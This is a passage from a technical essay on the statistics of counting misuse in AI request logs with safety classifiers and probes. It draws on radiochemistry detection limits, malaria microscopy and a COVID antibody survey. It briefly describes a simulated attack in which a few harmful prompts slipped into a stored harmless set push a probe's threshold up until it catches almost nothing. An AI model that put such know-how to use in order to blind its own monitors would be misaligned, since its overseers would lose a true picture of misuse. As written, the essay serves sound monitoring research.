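Hagen and colleagues also let the classifier abstain. They set two thresholds, counted events above the upper one as signal and events below the lower one as background, and left out everything in between. For this they used data from a gas-filled counter that measures two radioactive forms of argon, which scientists use to monitor compliance with nuclear treaties and to date groundwater. The amounts of argon are so small that electrical noise can swamp the real decays.

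With three possible outcomes, the correction needs four rates. Let p₁ be the share of signal events that the classifier counts as signal and q₁ the share that it counts as background. Let p₀ be the share of background events that it counts as background and q₀ the share that it counts as signal. If Y₁ events count as signal and Y₀ as background, the estimated number of signal events is

(p₀Y₁ − q₀Y₀) / (p₁p₀ − q₁q₀)

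This formula is the version in the paper's appendix; the equation in the main text has a misprint. If the classifier never abstains, the formula reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

When background events were 1,000 times as common as signal, the best pair of thresholds gave one third of the uncertainty of the most accurate single threshold. The benefit shrank as signal became more common. This threefold gain is the largest in the paper's results, smaller than the orders of magnitude claimed in its introduction for low signal.

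Part of the threefold gain may come from moving the upper threshold rather than from abstention, because the comparison is with the most accurate single threshold, which was already a poor choice. Abstention itself barely improves the count when a misuse classifier has few false positives. Take the earlier million-request log, with 100 harmful requests, s = 0.8 and f = 0.001. Suppose the classifier now abstains on 15% of harmful requests and 4.9% of harmless ones, all of which it previously passed. The company leaves out about 49,000 requests, but the standard error from Hagen's formula stays at 41 harmful requests, because false flags cause nearly all the uncertainty and abstaining removes none of them.

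Abstention may be more useful for unfamiliar material. Hagen and colleagues ran the argon counter in two abnormal modes that produced more bad pulses, and the classifier abstained on many pulses that fell between the two usual types. A company has no reliable error rates for requests unlike anything in its test data, so it could similarly set those requests aside and have people read a sample.

Requests with uncertain classifications could also go to a better classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this with Google's probes for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe that uses little compute classifies the clear cases and passes those with scores between two thresholds to a larger language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the larger model gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone.

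Adding a second classifier can also make a count worse. In *CT0* (2026), a first-stage classifier caught 88.9% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 6.7%. A version that passed uncertain requests to a second model caught 94.4%, but its false positive rate was 14.8%. This increased √f/s from 0.29 to 0.41, which would raise the detection limit by about 40%. The test had only 210 harmless requests, so the size of the change is uncertain. For blocking attacks, the higher sensitivity might still be worth the additional false positives.

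### From pulses to requests

The method applies to language with few changes. A logged request replaces the pulse, and the classifier's estimate of how likely the request is to be harmful replaces the score. The formulas do not depend on what produced the score, so they apply to both a probe and a language model that reads the text.

Some language models return only a yes or a no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. A company can recover a score from the probability that the model assigned to its answer, but this often works badly. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) found in *Iris Content Guard* that models that reason before they answer tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Many harmful and harmless requests then have nearly the same score, and raising the threshold removes both. Whole-number scores cause a milder form of the problem. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that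 at most 1% of 3,846 harmless sessions would exceed them. Their own probe flagged 38 sessions, the most this allowed, but Kimi K3, a language model that scores text from 0 to 100, flagged only 23. Many sessions shared the same score, so the next lower threshold would have flagged more than 38.

The assumption of independence is harder to apply to conversations. Radioactive atoms decay independently, but the parts of a conversation share a user and a subject. Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labeled each chunk separately. At the looser setting, their probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions, but 21.0% of the harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harmful ones. When they read some of these false positives, many seemed harmful, so labeling errors explain part of the difference.

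When a company counts chunks, the flags come in bursts, which the Poisson formulas do not allow for, and the false positive rate changes with prevalence. Nearly half of the test sessions contained something harmful, and the false positive rate for all harmless chunks in the test was 10.8%. In a log where almost every session is harmless, the rate would be closer to 0.80%. A company that used the test figure would overestimate its false positives more than thirteenfold and subtract far too many from its count. Counting whole sessions avoids both problems, as long as sessions are independent of one another and the company measures error rates per session.

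Using links between events can also lower the detection limit. Rodríguez Fernández and Hagen's group gave their classifier the arrival time of every particle, so that it could use the other particles when classifying each one. In a test on radioactive cesium escaping from a nuclear facility, this halved the detection limit. They suspect that the classifier became more likely to count a particle as cesium when other likely cesium particles had just arrived. A misuse classifier could likewise read a user's earlier requests before it scores the latest one. Its flags would then cluster, so the company could not rely on √B to estimate how much their number varies.

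### A more useful test score

If two classifiers have the same false positive rate, the one with the higher sensitivity (usually called recall in machine learning papers) has the lower detection limit. The most useful single figure from a test is therefore sensitivity at a fixed, low false positive rate. The number of requests needed to reach a given detection limit is proportional to 1/s², where s is the sensitivity, so a classifier with half the sensitivity needs four times as many requests.

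Classifiers with similar F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, can still differ widely in how many harmful requests they catch at a given false-positive rate. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier, Iris Content Guard, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their F1 scores on harmful requests were 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. At that setting, DeepSeek would need a log about three times as large to reach the same detection limit.

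AUROC has a similar weakness, because it averages over every false positive rate, including many that no company would accept. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught fewer than one case in five at a false positive rate of 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read. It reports sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate because harmless material is far more common in use.

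Even a score that penalizes false positives heavily can rank classifiers differently than their detection limits would. Kramár and colleagues weight a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Two of their probes had nearly equal weighted errors, 2.53% and 2.64%, across a wide range of tests. On short prompts, the first flagged 0.1% of ordinary traffic and missed 9.7% of attacks, while the second flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. For counting short attacks in ordinary traffic, the second probe's detection limit would be about 2.6 times the first's.

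The fixed rate must also be close to the one that the company will use. A false positive rate of 5% is far too high for rare misuse. At that rate, Iris Content Guard could not reliably detect misuse rarer than about one in 1,000 requests in a log of a million. Even a classifier with perfect sensitivity would have a √f/s of 0.22, nearly seven times that of classifier A. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a more useful rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how many attacks got through. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month. Its false positive rate on that traffic can hardly have been higher than 0.05%, because the flags included any true positives.

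Alfano and colleagues publish enough figures to compare classifiers by √f/s directly. They tested several on 1,000 harmful requests about cyberattacks and 750 harmless requests about security, with thresholds that they had already fixed on other data. At the stricter setting, two of them performed as follows:

| | Probe with "QV attention" | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.2% | 57.6% |
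| False positive rate | 2.40% | 0.13% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 84.4% | 78.7% |
| √f/s | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Detection limit, log of one million | 745 harmful requests | 214 harmful requests |

As with A and B, the less accurate classifier, Kimi K3, would count better. Its false positive rate is based on only one false flag among the 750 harmless requests, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.74%. Even then, its √f/s would be 0.15, which is still lower than the probe's. The harmless requests were unusually hard to classify because they all concerned security, so both classifiers would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary log.

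Choosing the threshold with the smallest √f/s can mislead a company when its test set is this small. At some high threshold the classifier will flag none of the harmless requests in the set, and √f/s will appear to be zero, as if the company could detect even the smallest amount of misuse. In another of Alfano's tests, Kimi K3 flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but its false positive rate could still be about 0.1%. A company should choose its threshold on one set of labeled requests and measure the error rates on another. The second set must be large enough to produce some false flags, and classifier B would produce only about ten in a million harmless requests.

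## Why a larger log stops helping

Under the formulas so far, a company with a large enough log can detect any misuse, however rare, but only if it knows the classifier's false positive rate exactly. If it has the rate slightly wrong, it subtracts the wrong number of false flags. That error grows in proportion to the log's size, while random variation grows only with the square root of that size.

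Suppose the company believes that f is 0.001, but the true value is 5% higher, at 0.00105. In a log of one million harmless requests, the company expects 1,000 flags and gets about 1,050. The surplus of 50 is close to the critical level of 52, so the risk of a false detection rises from 5% to nearly 50%. In a log of one billion harmless requests, the surplus is about 50,000 and the critical level is only 1,645. The company would certainly report misuse, and its estimate using the Rogan–Gladen correction would be about 63,000 harmful requests.

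### A bound on the background

Currie found the same weakness in the laboratories he visited for his 1984 manual. Almost everyone he met knew that counting was not the only source of error, but nearly all of them calculated detection limits from Poisson statistics alone. Laboratories also commonly used one average background for many samples. A longer count does not reduce an error in that average, so the limits they calculated for long counts were too optimistic.

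His remedy was a *relative bound*, ξ (the Greek letter xi). This is the largest error that the analyst thinks possible in the background count, as a fraction of that count. It adds one term to each formula:

critical level = ξB + 1.645√B

detection limit = 2ξB + 2.71 + 3.29√B

The critical level includes the bound once because the true background may be higher than the company believes. Up to ξB surplus flags could then be false, so the company disregards that many. The detection limit includes the bound twice because the true background may also be lower than the company believes. The first ξB true flags would then only make up the shortfall, and it would take another ξB true flags to exceed the raised critical level. As long as the true background stays within the bound, the risk of each wrong conclusion is at most about 5%, and usually less.

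Currie suggested default bounds of 5% for ordinary backgrounds and 1% for interference from other radioactive substances, for laboratories that had not studied their own errors in detail. He calculated that a laboratory needs about 15 measurements just to detect a constant error as large as the random variation in a single measurement. For a company, that could mean 15 sets of verified harmless requests, each as large as the log.

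At 5%, the bound outweighs random variation once the background B exceeds 1,082 counts, where 0.10B equals 3.29√B. At 1%, this happens at about 27,000 counts. The example classifier reaches 1,082 background counts in a log of 1.1 million requests. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users sent one request, it would produce 1.2 million false flags in a week.

In the million-request log, the 5% bound raises the critical level from 52 to 102 net flags. The 100 harmful requests add only about 80 flags on average, so they usually no longer count as a detection. Even if the company's background figure is exactly right, the net count exceeds 102 only one time in four. The detection limit rises from 107 to 207 net flags, which corresponds to 259 harmful requests.

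### The floor

Dividing the new detection limit by N(s − f) turns it into a prevalence:

detection limit for π = [2ξf + 3.29√(f/N) + 2.71/N] / (s − f)

As the log grows, the second and third terms shrink toward zero, but the first does not contain N. What remains is the *floor*, the prevalence below which detection stays unreliable however large the log:

floor = 2ξf / (s − f)

With f = 0.001, s = 0.8 and a 5% bound, the floor is 125 harmful requests per million. The table shows how the detection limit approaches this floor as the log grows.

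| Requests in the log | Detection limit, background known exactly | Detection limit, 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 446 per million | 571 per million |
| 1 million | 134 per million | 259 per million |
| 10 million | 42 per million | 167 per million |
| 100 million | 13 per million | 138 per million |
| 1 billion | 4 per million | 129 per million |

The bound makes little difference for the first hundred thousand requests. After ten million, even a hundred times as many requests lowers the detection limit by less than a quarter.

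At the floor, true flags amount to 2ξ times the false ones. For a 5% bound that is a tenth, so about one flag in eleven is correct, whichever classifier is used. A company that knows its background only to within 5% therefore cannot reliably detect misuse from the flag count alone in any log where precision, the share of flags that are correct, is below about 9%. The example log falls below this limit, with a precision of 7.4%. Reviewers can estimate precision directly by reading a sample of the flagged requests, which gives the company a way to detect misuse below the floor.

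Measuring misuse has a higher floor than detecting it. To keep the possible error in the background to no more than a tenth of the net count, the net count must be at least 10ξB. For the example classifier, the floor for measurement is 626 harmful requests per million, five times the floor for detection.

Currie's method cautiously adds the bound at its full size, but the floor would remain if the company instead treated 5% as the standard deviation of a random error and added that error's variance to the Poisson variance. In a very large log, the detection limit would then approach 3.29ξf/(s − f), or 206 per million. This is higher than the 125 per million from Currie's method because a standard deviation of 5% allows for errors larger than 5%.

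An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Currie allowed for a 10% error in the factor that converts counts into radioactivity by multiplying the detection limit by 1.1. For a log, the equivalent allowance raises the floor from 125 to 138 per million. A wrong sensitivity shifts an estimate by some percentage, but it can't produce excess flags in a harmless log.

The floor applies to the amount of misuse, not to changes in it. If the company's estimate of the false positive rate is off by the same amount in two successive months, the error cancels when it subtracts one month's count from the other's. With a billion requests in each month, it could detect an increase of about 6 per million, even though it could not detect a steady 100 per million. But this works only if the false positive rate stays almost perfectly constant. A 0.5% rise in that rate, from 0.001 to 0.001005, would look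 like the same increase in misuse.

### Choosing a classifier for a very large log

Random variation in false flags depends on √f, so the earlier comparison of classifiers used √f/s. The floor depends on f itself, so a company with a very large log should compare classifiers by f/s instead. This makes a low false positive rate even more valuable, because halving f halves the floor but lowers the random part of the detection limit by only 29%.

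For classifiers A (sensitivity 0.95, false positive rate 0.001) and B (0.30 and 0.00001), the 5% bound widens B's lead on a log of one billion requests:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| f/s | 0.00105 | 0.000033 |
| Background count | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection limit, background known exactly | 3.5 per million | 1.1 per million |
| Detection limit, 5% bound | 109 per million | 4.4 per million |
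| Floor | 105 per million | 3.3 per million |

A's limit rises about thirtyfold and B's fourfold. B can now detect misuse 25 times rarer than A can. A larger log would not let A match B, because A's limit is already within 4% of its floor.

With the bound, a poor choice of threshold also raises the detection limit more. In the earlier model with two normal curves, a 5% bound raises the limit from 985 harmful requests per million to about 8,700 at the most accurate threshold, but only from 127 to 138 near the best threshold, where false flags are rare. For the Iris Cyber Probe, the stricter of the two published settings halves √f/s, but it cuts f/s almost fivefold, from 0.058 to 0.012, and lowers the floor by the same factor.

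These comparisons assume the same relative bound for every classifier. This favors B, because a false-flag rate is harder to measure when false flags are rarer.

### How large the test set must be

Currie's 5% was a default. A company can calculate part of its own uncertainty from the test it used to measure f. Suppose it ran the classifier on m harmless requests. The earlier formula for a background that comes from a count, written in terms of rates, is then approximately

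detection limit for π ≈ 3.29√(f/N + f/m) / s

The log and the test set enter it in exactly the same way, so the smaller of the two largely determines the limit. With f = 0.001 and s = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Harmless requests in the test set | Detection limit, log of 1 million | Detection limit, log of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,307 per million | 1,301 per million |
| 100,000 | 431 per million | 411 per million |
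| 1 million | 184 per million | 130 per million |
| 10 million | 136 per million | 41 per million |

A company that tested its classifier on 10,000 harmless requests cannot reliably detect harmful requests if they make up less than about 1.3 in 1,000 of its log. Making the log a thousand times larger lowers this limit by less than 1%. The 1.3 figure relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate here because the test would produce only about ten false flags. An exact Poisson calculation gives a higher limit of about 1.6 in 1,000.

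The company needs about 400 false flags to estimate f with a standard error of 5%, because a Poisson count of 400 has a standard deviation of 20. At a false positive rate of 0.001, that takes 400,000 harmless requests. Currie's bound requires more false flags because it is supposed to cover the largest plausible error. If the company wants only a 5% risk that its estimate is more than 5% too low, it needs 1,082 false flags, or about 1.1 million harmless requests. The bound also overtakes random error at a background of 1,082 false flags, because 1.645 standard deviations of that count equal 5% of it.

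Reaching even the 5% standard error for classifier B would take 40 million harmless requests, but B is still the better choice with a smaller test set. With 400,000 harmless requests and an unlimited log, the formula gives a detection limit of 173 per million for A and 55 for B. Because B would produce only about four false flags in this test, an exact calculation raises its limit to about 87, still half of A's. When the size of the test set is the only source of uncertainty, √f/s is again the right measure for comparing classifiers. The measure f/s applies only to errors that stay a fixed fraction of the background.

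The number of harmless test requests needed grows with the square of the misuse's rarity, so a misuse ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many. Even with an unlimited log, detecting a misuse that occurs in one request in 100,000 would require about 170 million harmless test requests with the example classifier and about 12 million with Classifier B.

The problem remains even when a test produces no false flags, because the classifier's false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/m, where m is the number of harmless sessions tested. Kimi K3, for example, had no false flags on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If a classifier with this result caught 80% of harmful sessions, it still could not reliably detect misuse that occurred in fewer than about 1.2 sessions per 1,000.

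A company might try to use fewer test items by fitting a normal curve to the scores of harmless requests and estimating f from the curve's tail. Patrone and Kearsley (2020), in *Classification Under Uncertainty*, criticize a similar shortcut in antibody testing. Many antibody tests count a sample as positive if it is more than three standard deviations from the average negative sample. A normal distribution has 99.7% of its values within that range, but distributions in general are guaranteed to have only about 88%. The false positive rate could therefore be many times the estimate from the curve, and the error is likely to be worst for rare conditions, where false positives come from the extreme tail.

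All of these figures assume that the harmless test requests resemble those in the log. If live requests differ, for example because people discuss a new topic, the false positive rate may change, and a larger test set of the old kind will not show it.

### Malaria parasites in more blood

Medical researchers have found the same detection floor in programs that look for malaria parasites under a microscope. In *Driving down Poisson error can offset classification error in clinical tasks*, Delahunt, Mehanian and Horning (2024) ask whether a program can make up for its mistakes by examining more blood than a person has time for.

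Under World Health Organization guidelines, a microscopist examines about one sixteenth of a microliter of blood. Delahunt and colleagues assume the microscopist never makes a mistake, so a single parasite proves infection. The detection limit is then about 50 parasites per microliter, or an average of three in the examined blood. The limit for a log with no background is also an average of three.

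The program sometimes counts other objects as parasites, more often in some patients' blood than in others'. Let σ be the standard deviation of this false positive rate between patients, in objects per microliter, and V the volume of blood in microliters. To avoid diagnosing healthy people, the program needs a threshold 1.65σV above the average number of false positives. An infected patient's blood may produce up to 1.65σV fewer false positives than average, so the program must find more than 3.3σV real parasites to exceed the threshold.

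This requirement and the number of parasites in the blood examined both grow in proportion to V, so beyond a certain volume, more blood no longer helps. In Delahunt and colleagues' example, the program finds 85% of parasites and σ is 10 per microliter. It can detect 70 parasites per microliter by examining 0.2 microliters, about three times the standard volume. They call a limit of 50 parasites per microliter, which would match the microscopist, "not feasible".

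That is a little too strong. Their formula implies a floor of 3.3 × 10/0.85, or about 39 parasites per microliter, so a limit of 50 is possible in principle, but it would take about one microliter of blood, 16 times the standard volume. No amount of blood would make 35 per microliter reliably detectable.

Examining more blood works much better for measuring heavy infections. Delahunt and colleagues also consider a stronger program that finds 95% of parasites, again with σ at 10. At 100 parasites per microliter, the variation in false positives adds an error of about 11%, whatever the volume of blood. At 10,000 parasites per microliter, it adds about 0.1%, and most of the remaining error comes from other sources, including variation in how many parasites the program finds. Their title is right when parasites are common, but when they are rare, the program has to make fewer or more consistent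 mistakes.

The malaria floor comes from variation between patients, which matters because a doctor needs a separate answer for each one. A company has the same problem when it tries to tell whether a particular user is misusing a model, since some harmless users attract far more false flags than others. These differences largely average out in a total over millions of independent users, but an error in the average false positive rate does not.

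### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 people for coronavirus antibodies, a sign of past infection, in early April 2020 (*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, 2020). Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population and correcting for the test's errors, they estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, well below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated from areas with outbreaks.

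The result depended on the false positive rate. The manufacturer had run the test on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic, and two were positive. Bendavid and colleagues ran it on 30 more and found no false positives. Two in 401 is a rate of 0.5%, which would produce about 17 false positives in the survey. But the 95% interval for that rate ran from 0.1% to 1.7%, and a rate of 1.7% would produce about 57 false positives, more than the 50 positives in the survey.

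If nobody in the survey had been infected, the 52 positives would be spread at random over 3,731 tests, 401 of them on the older samples. By an exact test of the kind described earlier, two or fewer would fall among the older samples about 7% of the time, so the evidence falls just short of a detection at the usual 5% risk.

A larger survey would hardly have helped. With 401 harmless samples, a false positive rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives a detection limit of about 1.54%. Testing an unlimited number of people would have lowered it only to about 1.45%. These figures are rough because they rest on only two false positives, but the older samples clearly account for most of the uncertainty.

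The highest estimate, 4.16%, used only the local test data. None of the 30 older samples in that data tested positive, so the calculation used a false positive rate of zero, although 30 negative results are compatible with a rate of almost 10%. Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged that if new data showed a false positive rate above 2.1%, their central estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero.

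Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, estimated the prevalence and both error rates together, so their result included uncertainty about the test. Without weighting the sample, they got a 95% interval for prevalence of 0 to 1.8%. Treating the test's error rates as known would have given an estimate of 1.3% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which looks like clear evidence of infection. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *A Re-analysis of Bendavid et al*, also estimated all three together and got a range of 0.27% to 3.21%.

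Bendavid and colleagues then revised their paper with more test data, bringing the total to 3,324 samples without antibodies from 13 studies. Sixteen tested positive, again about 0.5%. The test set was now almost as large as the survey. If the false positive rate was the same everywhere, the survey's 50 positives were far too many to be due to chance. The revised estimate before weighting was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*.

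But the false positive rate varied between studies. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists the results of each one. Seven studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples combined. The other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%, which is higher than the share of positives in the survey. Grouping the studies by their results exaggerates the difference, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. At the overall rate, the largest study, with 1,102 samples, had only a 0.5% chance of finding no false positives.

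If the error rate varies between studies, the survey had its own unknown rate, and the older data can only show the range in which it probably lay. For estimating that range, the 3,324 samples are closer to 13 observations. Gelman and Carpenter therefore let both error rates differ from study to study. Assuming these differences were moderate, they got an interval of 0.1% to 2.1% for the prevalence. Gelman's earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), had given 0.3% to 2.4%. That interval was wider than the revised paper's, and Gelman attributed most of the extra width to the same variation.

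When Gelman and Carpenter assumed less about how much the error rates varied, their interval ran from 0 to 16%. The upper end was high because only three studies had measured the test's sensitivity. If the test missed nearly everyone who had been infected, a few positives could represent many infections. The false positive rate mainly affected the lower end, and so determined whether the survey had detected any infections.

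Gelman and Carpenter found that the data were compatible both with the original claim and with almost no infections in the county. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* offers some outside evidence for a low rate. It reports antibodies in one of 387 hospital patients and one of 1,000 blood donors in the San Francisco Bay Area that spring. Neither group was a random sample of residents, but both rates are far below what the Santa Clara survey could have detected.

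A company can run the same check that undermined the revised estimate by dividing its harmless test requests by source, such as product, language or month, and comparing the false positive rates. If the rates differ by more than chance allows, their spread gives a better estimate of ξ than the total number of requests does.

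## Error rates that differ between the test set and the live log

A chemist can measure the background with a blank, and MARLAP distinguishes several kinds. An empty source of the right shape may be enough for a radioactive substance that comes only from human activity, because the laboratory's water and reagents are unlikely to contain any. Uranium and radium occur naturally and can contaminate both, so a laboratory testing for them often has to put its reagents through the whole procedure and measure the result. A company has no equivalent for live traffic, because to make a blank from last month's log it would have to remove the harmful requests, and it doesn't know which ones they are.

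Running the classifier on live requests does not solve the problem, because the flag rate, f + π(s − f), depends on both the false positive rate and the prevalence. With a sensitivity of 0.8, each row of this table produces the same 1,080 flags per million requests:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests per million |
|---|---|
| 0.00108 | 0 |
| 0.00100 | 100 |
| 0.00080 | 350 |
| 0 | 1,350 |

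The last row is a ceiling that the company can calculate from the flag rate and the sensitivity alone. A more precise estimate requires a false positive rate from another source. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) says that estimating any classifier's performance from unlabeled data requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. It recommends labeling a small new sample when the data may have changed severely.

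Chemists can also underestimate false positives when they rely on blanks. Currie's 1984 manual cites trials in which laboratories tested unidentified samples for traces of a dioxin. False positives rose from 19% for blank standards to over 90% for samples of human milk. The company has a more severe version of this problem, because its test requests may differ from the live ones in ways it has never examined.

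### Substitutes for a blank

The easiest substitute is a set of synthetic requests. The company can have a language model write as many prompts as it needs, and it knows they are harmless because it asked for harmless ones. But they may not resemble real requests, and classifiers are sensitive to such differences. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 public collections of prompts, many of them entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a probe could score well partly by recognizing the collection. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

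Even real questions can give the wrong false positive rate if they come from a narrow source. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an earlier Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical weapons. It refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 live conversations, but its false positive rate was 1.50% on one set of technical chemistry questions and 26.05% on another. A company that took its background rate from the second set would expect almost 70 times as many flags as the live log produced.

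Sharma and colleagues treat the additional refusals on live traffic as false positives. That is reasonable for judging how often the system wrongly refuses ordinary users, since nearly all of the additional refused requests are harmless. A company counting misuse can't do the same, because it would be assuming that the number it wants to measure is zero.

An older log contains real requests, but some of them are harmful. If the error rates have not changed, comparing its flag rate with the current one shows how much misuse has changed, but not how much there was to begin with. The Santa Clara survey avoided this problem by using test results for blood from before the pandemic. A few kinds of misuse begin on a known date, such as attacks on a newly disclosed software flaw. A log from the month before the disclosure contains no requests for those attacks, but it also lacks administrators' harmless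 questions about the flaw, which are the requests most likely to cause false flags.

Hand-labeled live requests match the live log best. Reviewers read a random sample from the log, remove the harmful requests they find, and treat the rest as a blank. Any harmful requests they miss stay in the blank and raise its flag rate, so the company in effect subtracts them from its estimate. If 20 per million remain, the company estimates a true prevalence of 100 per million as 80.

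The larger problem is the size of the sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small hand-labeled set with a much larger set judged only by a language model. Its method estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the labeled set makes plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% in a version that treats groups of items separately. For rare misuse, the ranges are too wide. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the example log would contain about one harmful request and ten false flags. If the classifier caught the harmful one, the method would allow a false positive rate from about 0.0007 to 0.0015 and a sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.94. In a log of a million requests, there could then be anywhere from about 700 to 1,500 false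 flags, while the true flags add only 80. Reviewers can get much better estimates by choosing which requests to read instead of sampling at random.

### New users and new topics

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when only the share of harmful items in the log changes and the classifier treats each class as it did before. This is called a *prior probability shift*, one of two important kinds of change that *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) singles out. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 95.5% in two pools made up mostly of real cases. It fell to 18.3% in a third pool where only 10.5% were real, close to the 17.7% predicted from the detector's error rates.

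The second kind, *covariate shift*, is a change in the mix of inputs. It can change the false positive rate even if the classifier treats each type of request as before. Kramár and colleagues report that their AlphaEvolve probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary short coding prompts but 5.37% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If 1% of a log consists of such security questions and the rest is ordinary short coding prompts, the overall false positive rate is about 0.15%, and more than a third of the false flags come from the security questions. If their share rises from 1% to 1.15%, the overall rate rises by 5%, which reaches Currie's default bound. A widely reported hack could easily increase the share by more.

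The company can correct for this by measuring the false positive rate for each topic and weighting those rates by the current month's mix of topics, estimated from the log. Shen and colleagues similarly give each group of items its own error rates. The method works only while the rates within each topic stay stable.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) examines how changes in the data affect classifiers that may decline to answer. When only the mix of classes changed, reweighting the data raised precision from 75.3% back to 93.5%, though the classifier then answered fewer than half of the cases. When the correct answers changed for the same inputs, reweighting had nothing to correct. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Such a change could occur in a chatbot log if a harmless phrase became slang for something illegal.

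### A changed model, classifier or policy

Probes read a model's internal activity, so an update to the model can change their scores even if users send the same prompts. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that systems that use probes are usually built on the assumption that the model's internal representations stay stable across updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested that assumption on public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped the model for a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

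The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by about 95% in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Nearly all of the first nine cases compared a raw model with its chat-trained version, which is a bigger change than most product updates. The other nine were mostly updates to models already trained for chat, and in three of them the rate changed by a factor of two or more. Shire and Kim count a case as undamaged if the rate changed by less than that, but a company that relies on a 5% bound can't. By the 5% standard, only two of the 18 cases held steady.

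The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same while many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In the worst case, a company that kept using the old error rates would calculate that 37% of a completely harmless log was harmful. When the false positive rate collapsed, harmful prompts could make up about 2.6% of the log before there were more flags than the company expected from harmless prompts alone.

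Shire and Kim also tested a simple repair, in which the company scores its stored harmless prompts with the new model and moves the threshold until 1% of them exceed it again. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels. However, the prompts used to check the repair came from the same collections as the stored ones. Shire and Kim cite another 2026 study in which the repair worked only when the stored prompts came from the population that the company had used to validate the threshold.

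The stored prompts must also be free of harmful ones. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They were simulating an attack, but a company could do similar damage by accident if it used raw live traffic as its harmless set and the share of harmful requests was close to its target false positive rate.

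Replacing the classifier changes the background rate more visibly. Sharma and colleagues reported a rate of 0.38% on live traffic for one generation of Anthropic's system, and Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% for a later one. On a chart of monthly flags, that change would look like an 87% drop in misuse.

The false positive rate also depends on the written policy that defines what to block. Sharma and colleagues trained another version of their system by the same method but with a different policy, and put its false positive rate on live traffic at about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38%. A company that changes its classifier or its policy can run the old and new versions on the same month of requests to see how much of the change in flags comes from the switch, but it still has to measure the new version's error rates.

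### Flags that arrive in bursts

Even if the average background stays the same, repeated requests can make the count vary by more than √B. A script may send the same harmless prompt every minute, or a whole class of students may paste in the same assignment. Test sets tend to hide this variation because researchers sensibly remove duplicates. Shire and Kim dropped repeated texts from one data set and kept near-duplicates together in the other, so that copies of the same prompt could not appear in both training and testing.

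If sources act independently, the variance of the background is approximately the sum of the squared false-flag counts from each source. When every source produces one flag, this equals the number of flags, as in the Poisson formula. If the example log averages 900 single false flags and two scripts that produce 50 each, the expected background is still 1,000, but the variance is 900 × 1² + 2 × 50² = 5,900. The standard deviation rises from 32 to 77, although only a tenth of the flags come from scripts.

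A company that kept the usual critical level of 52 net flags would make a false detection in about 23% of harmless logs instead of 5%. Using the larger standard deviation raises the critical level to 126 and the detection limit from 107 to 255 net flags, or about 320 harmful requests. The company would need a log about six times as large to make up for the bursts. The actual risk of a false detection at the higher critical level is about 6%, because the normal curve is only approximate when the number of scripts is small and the total changes in jumps of 50.

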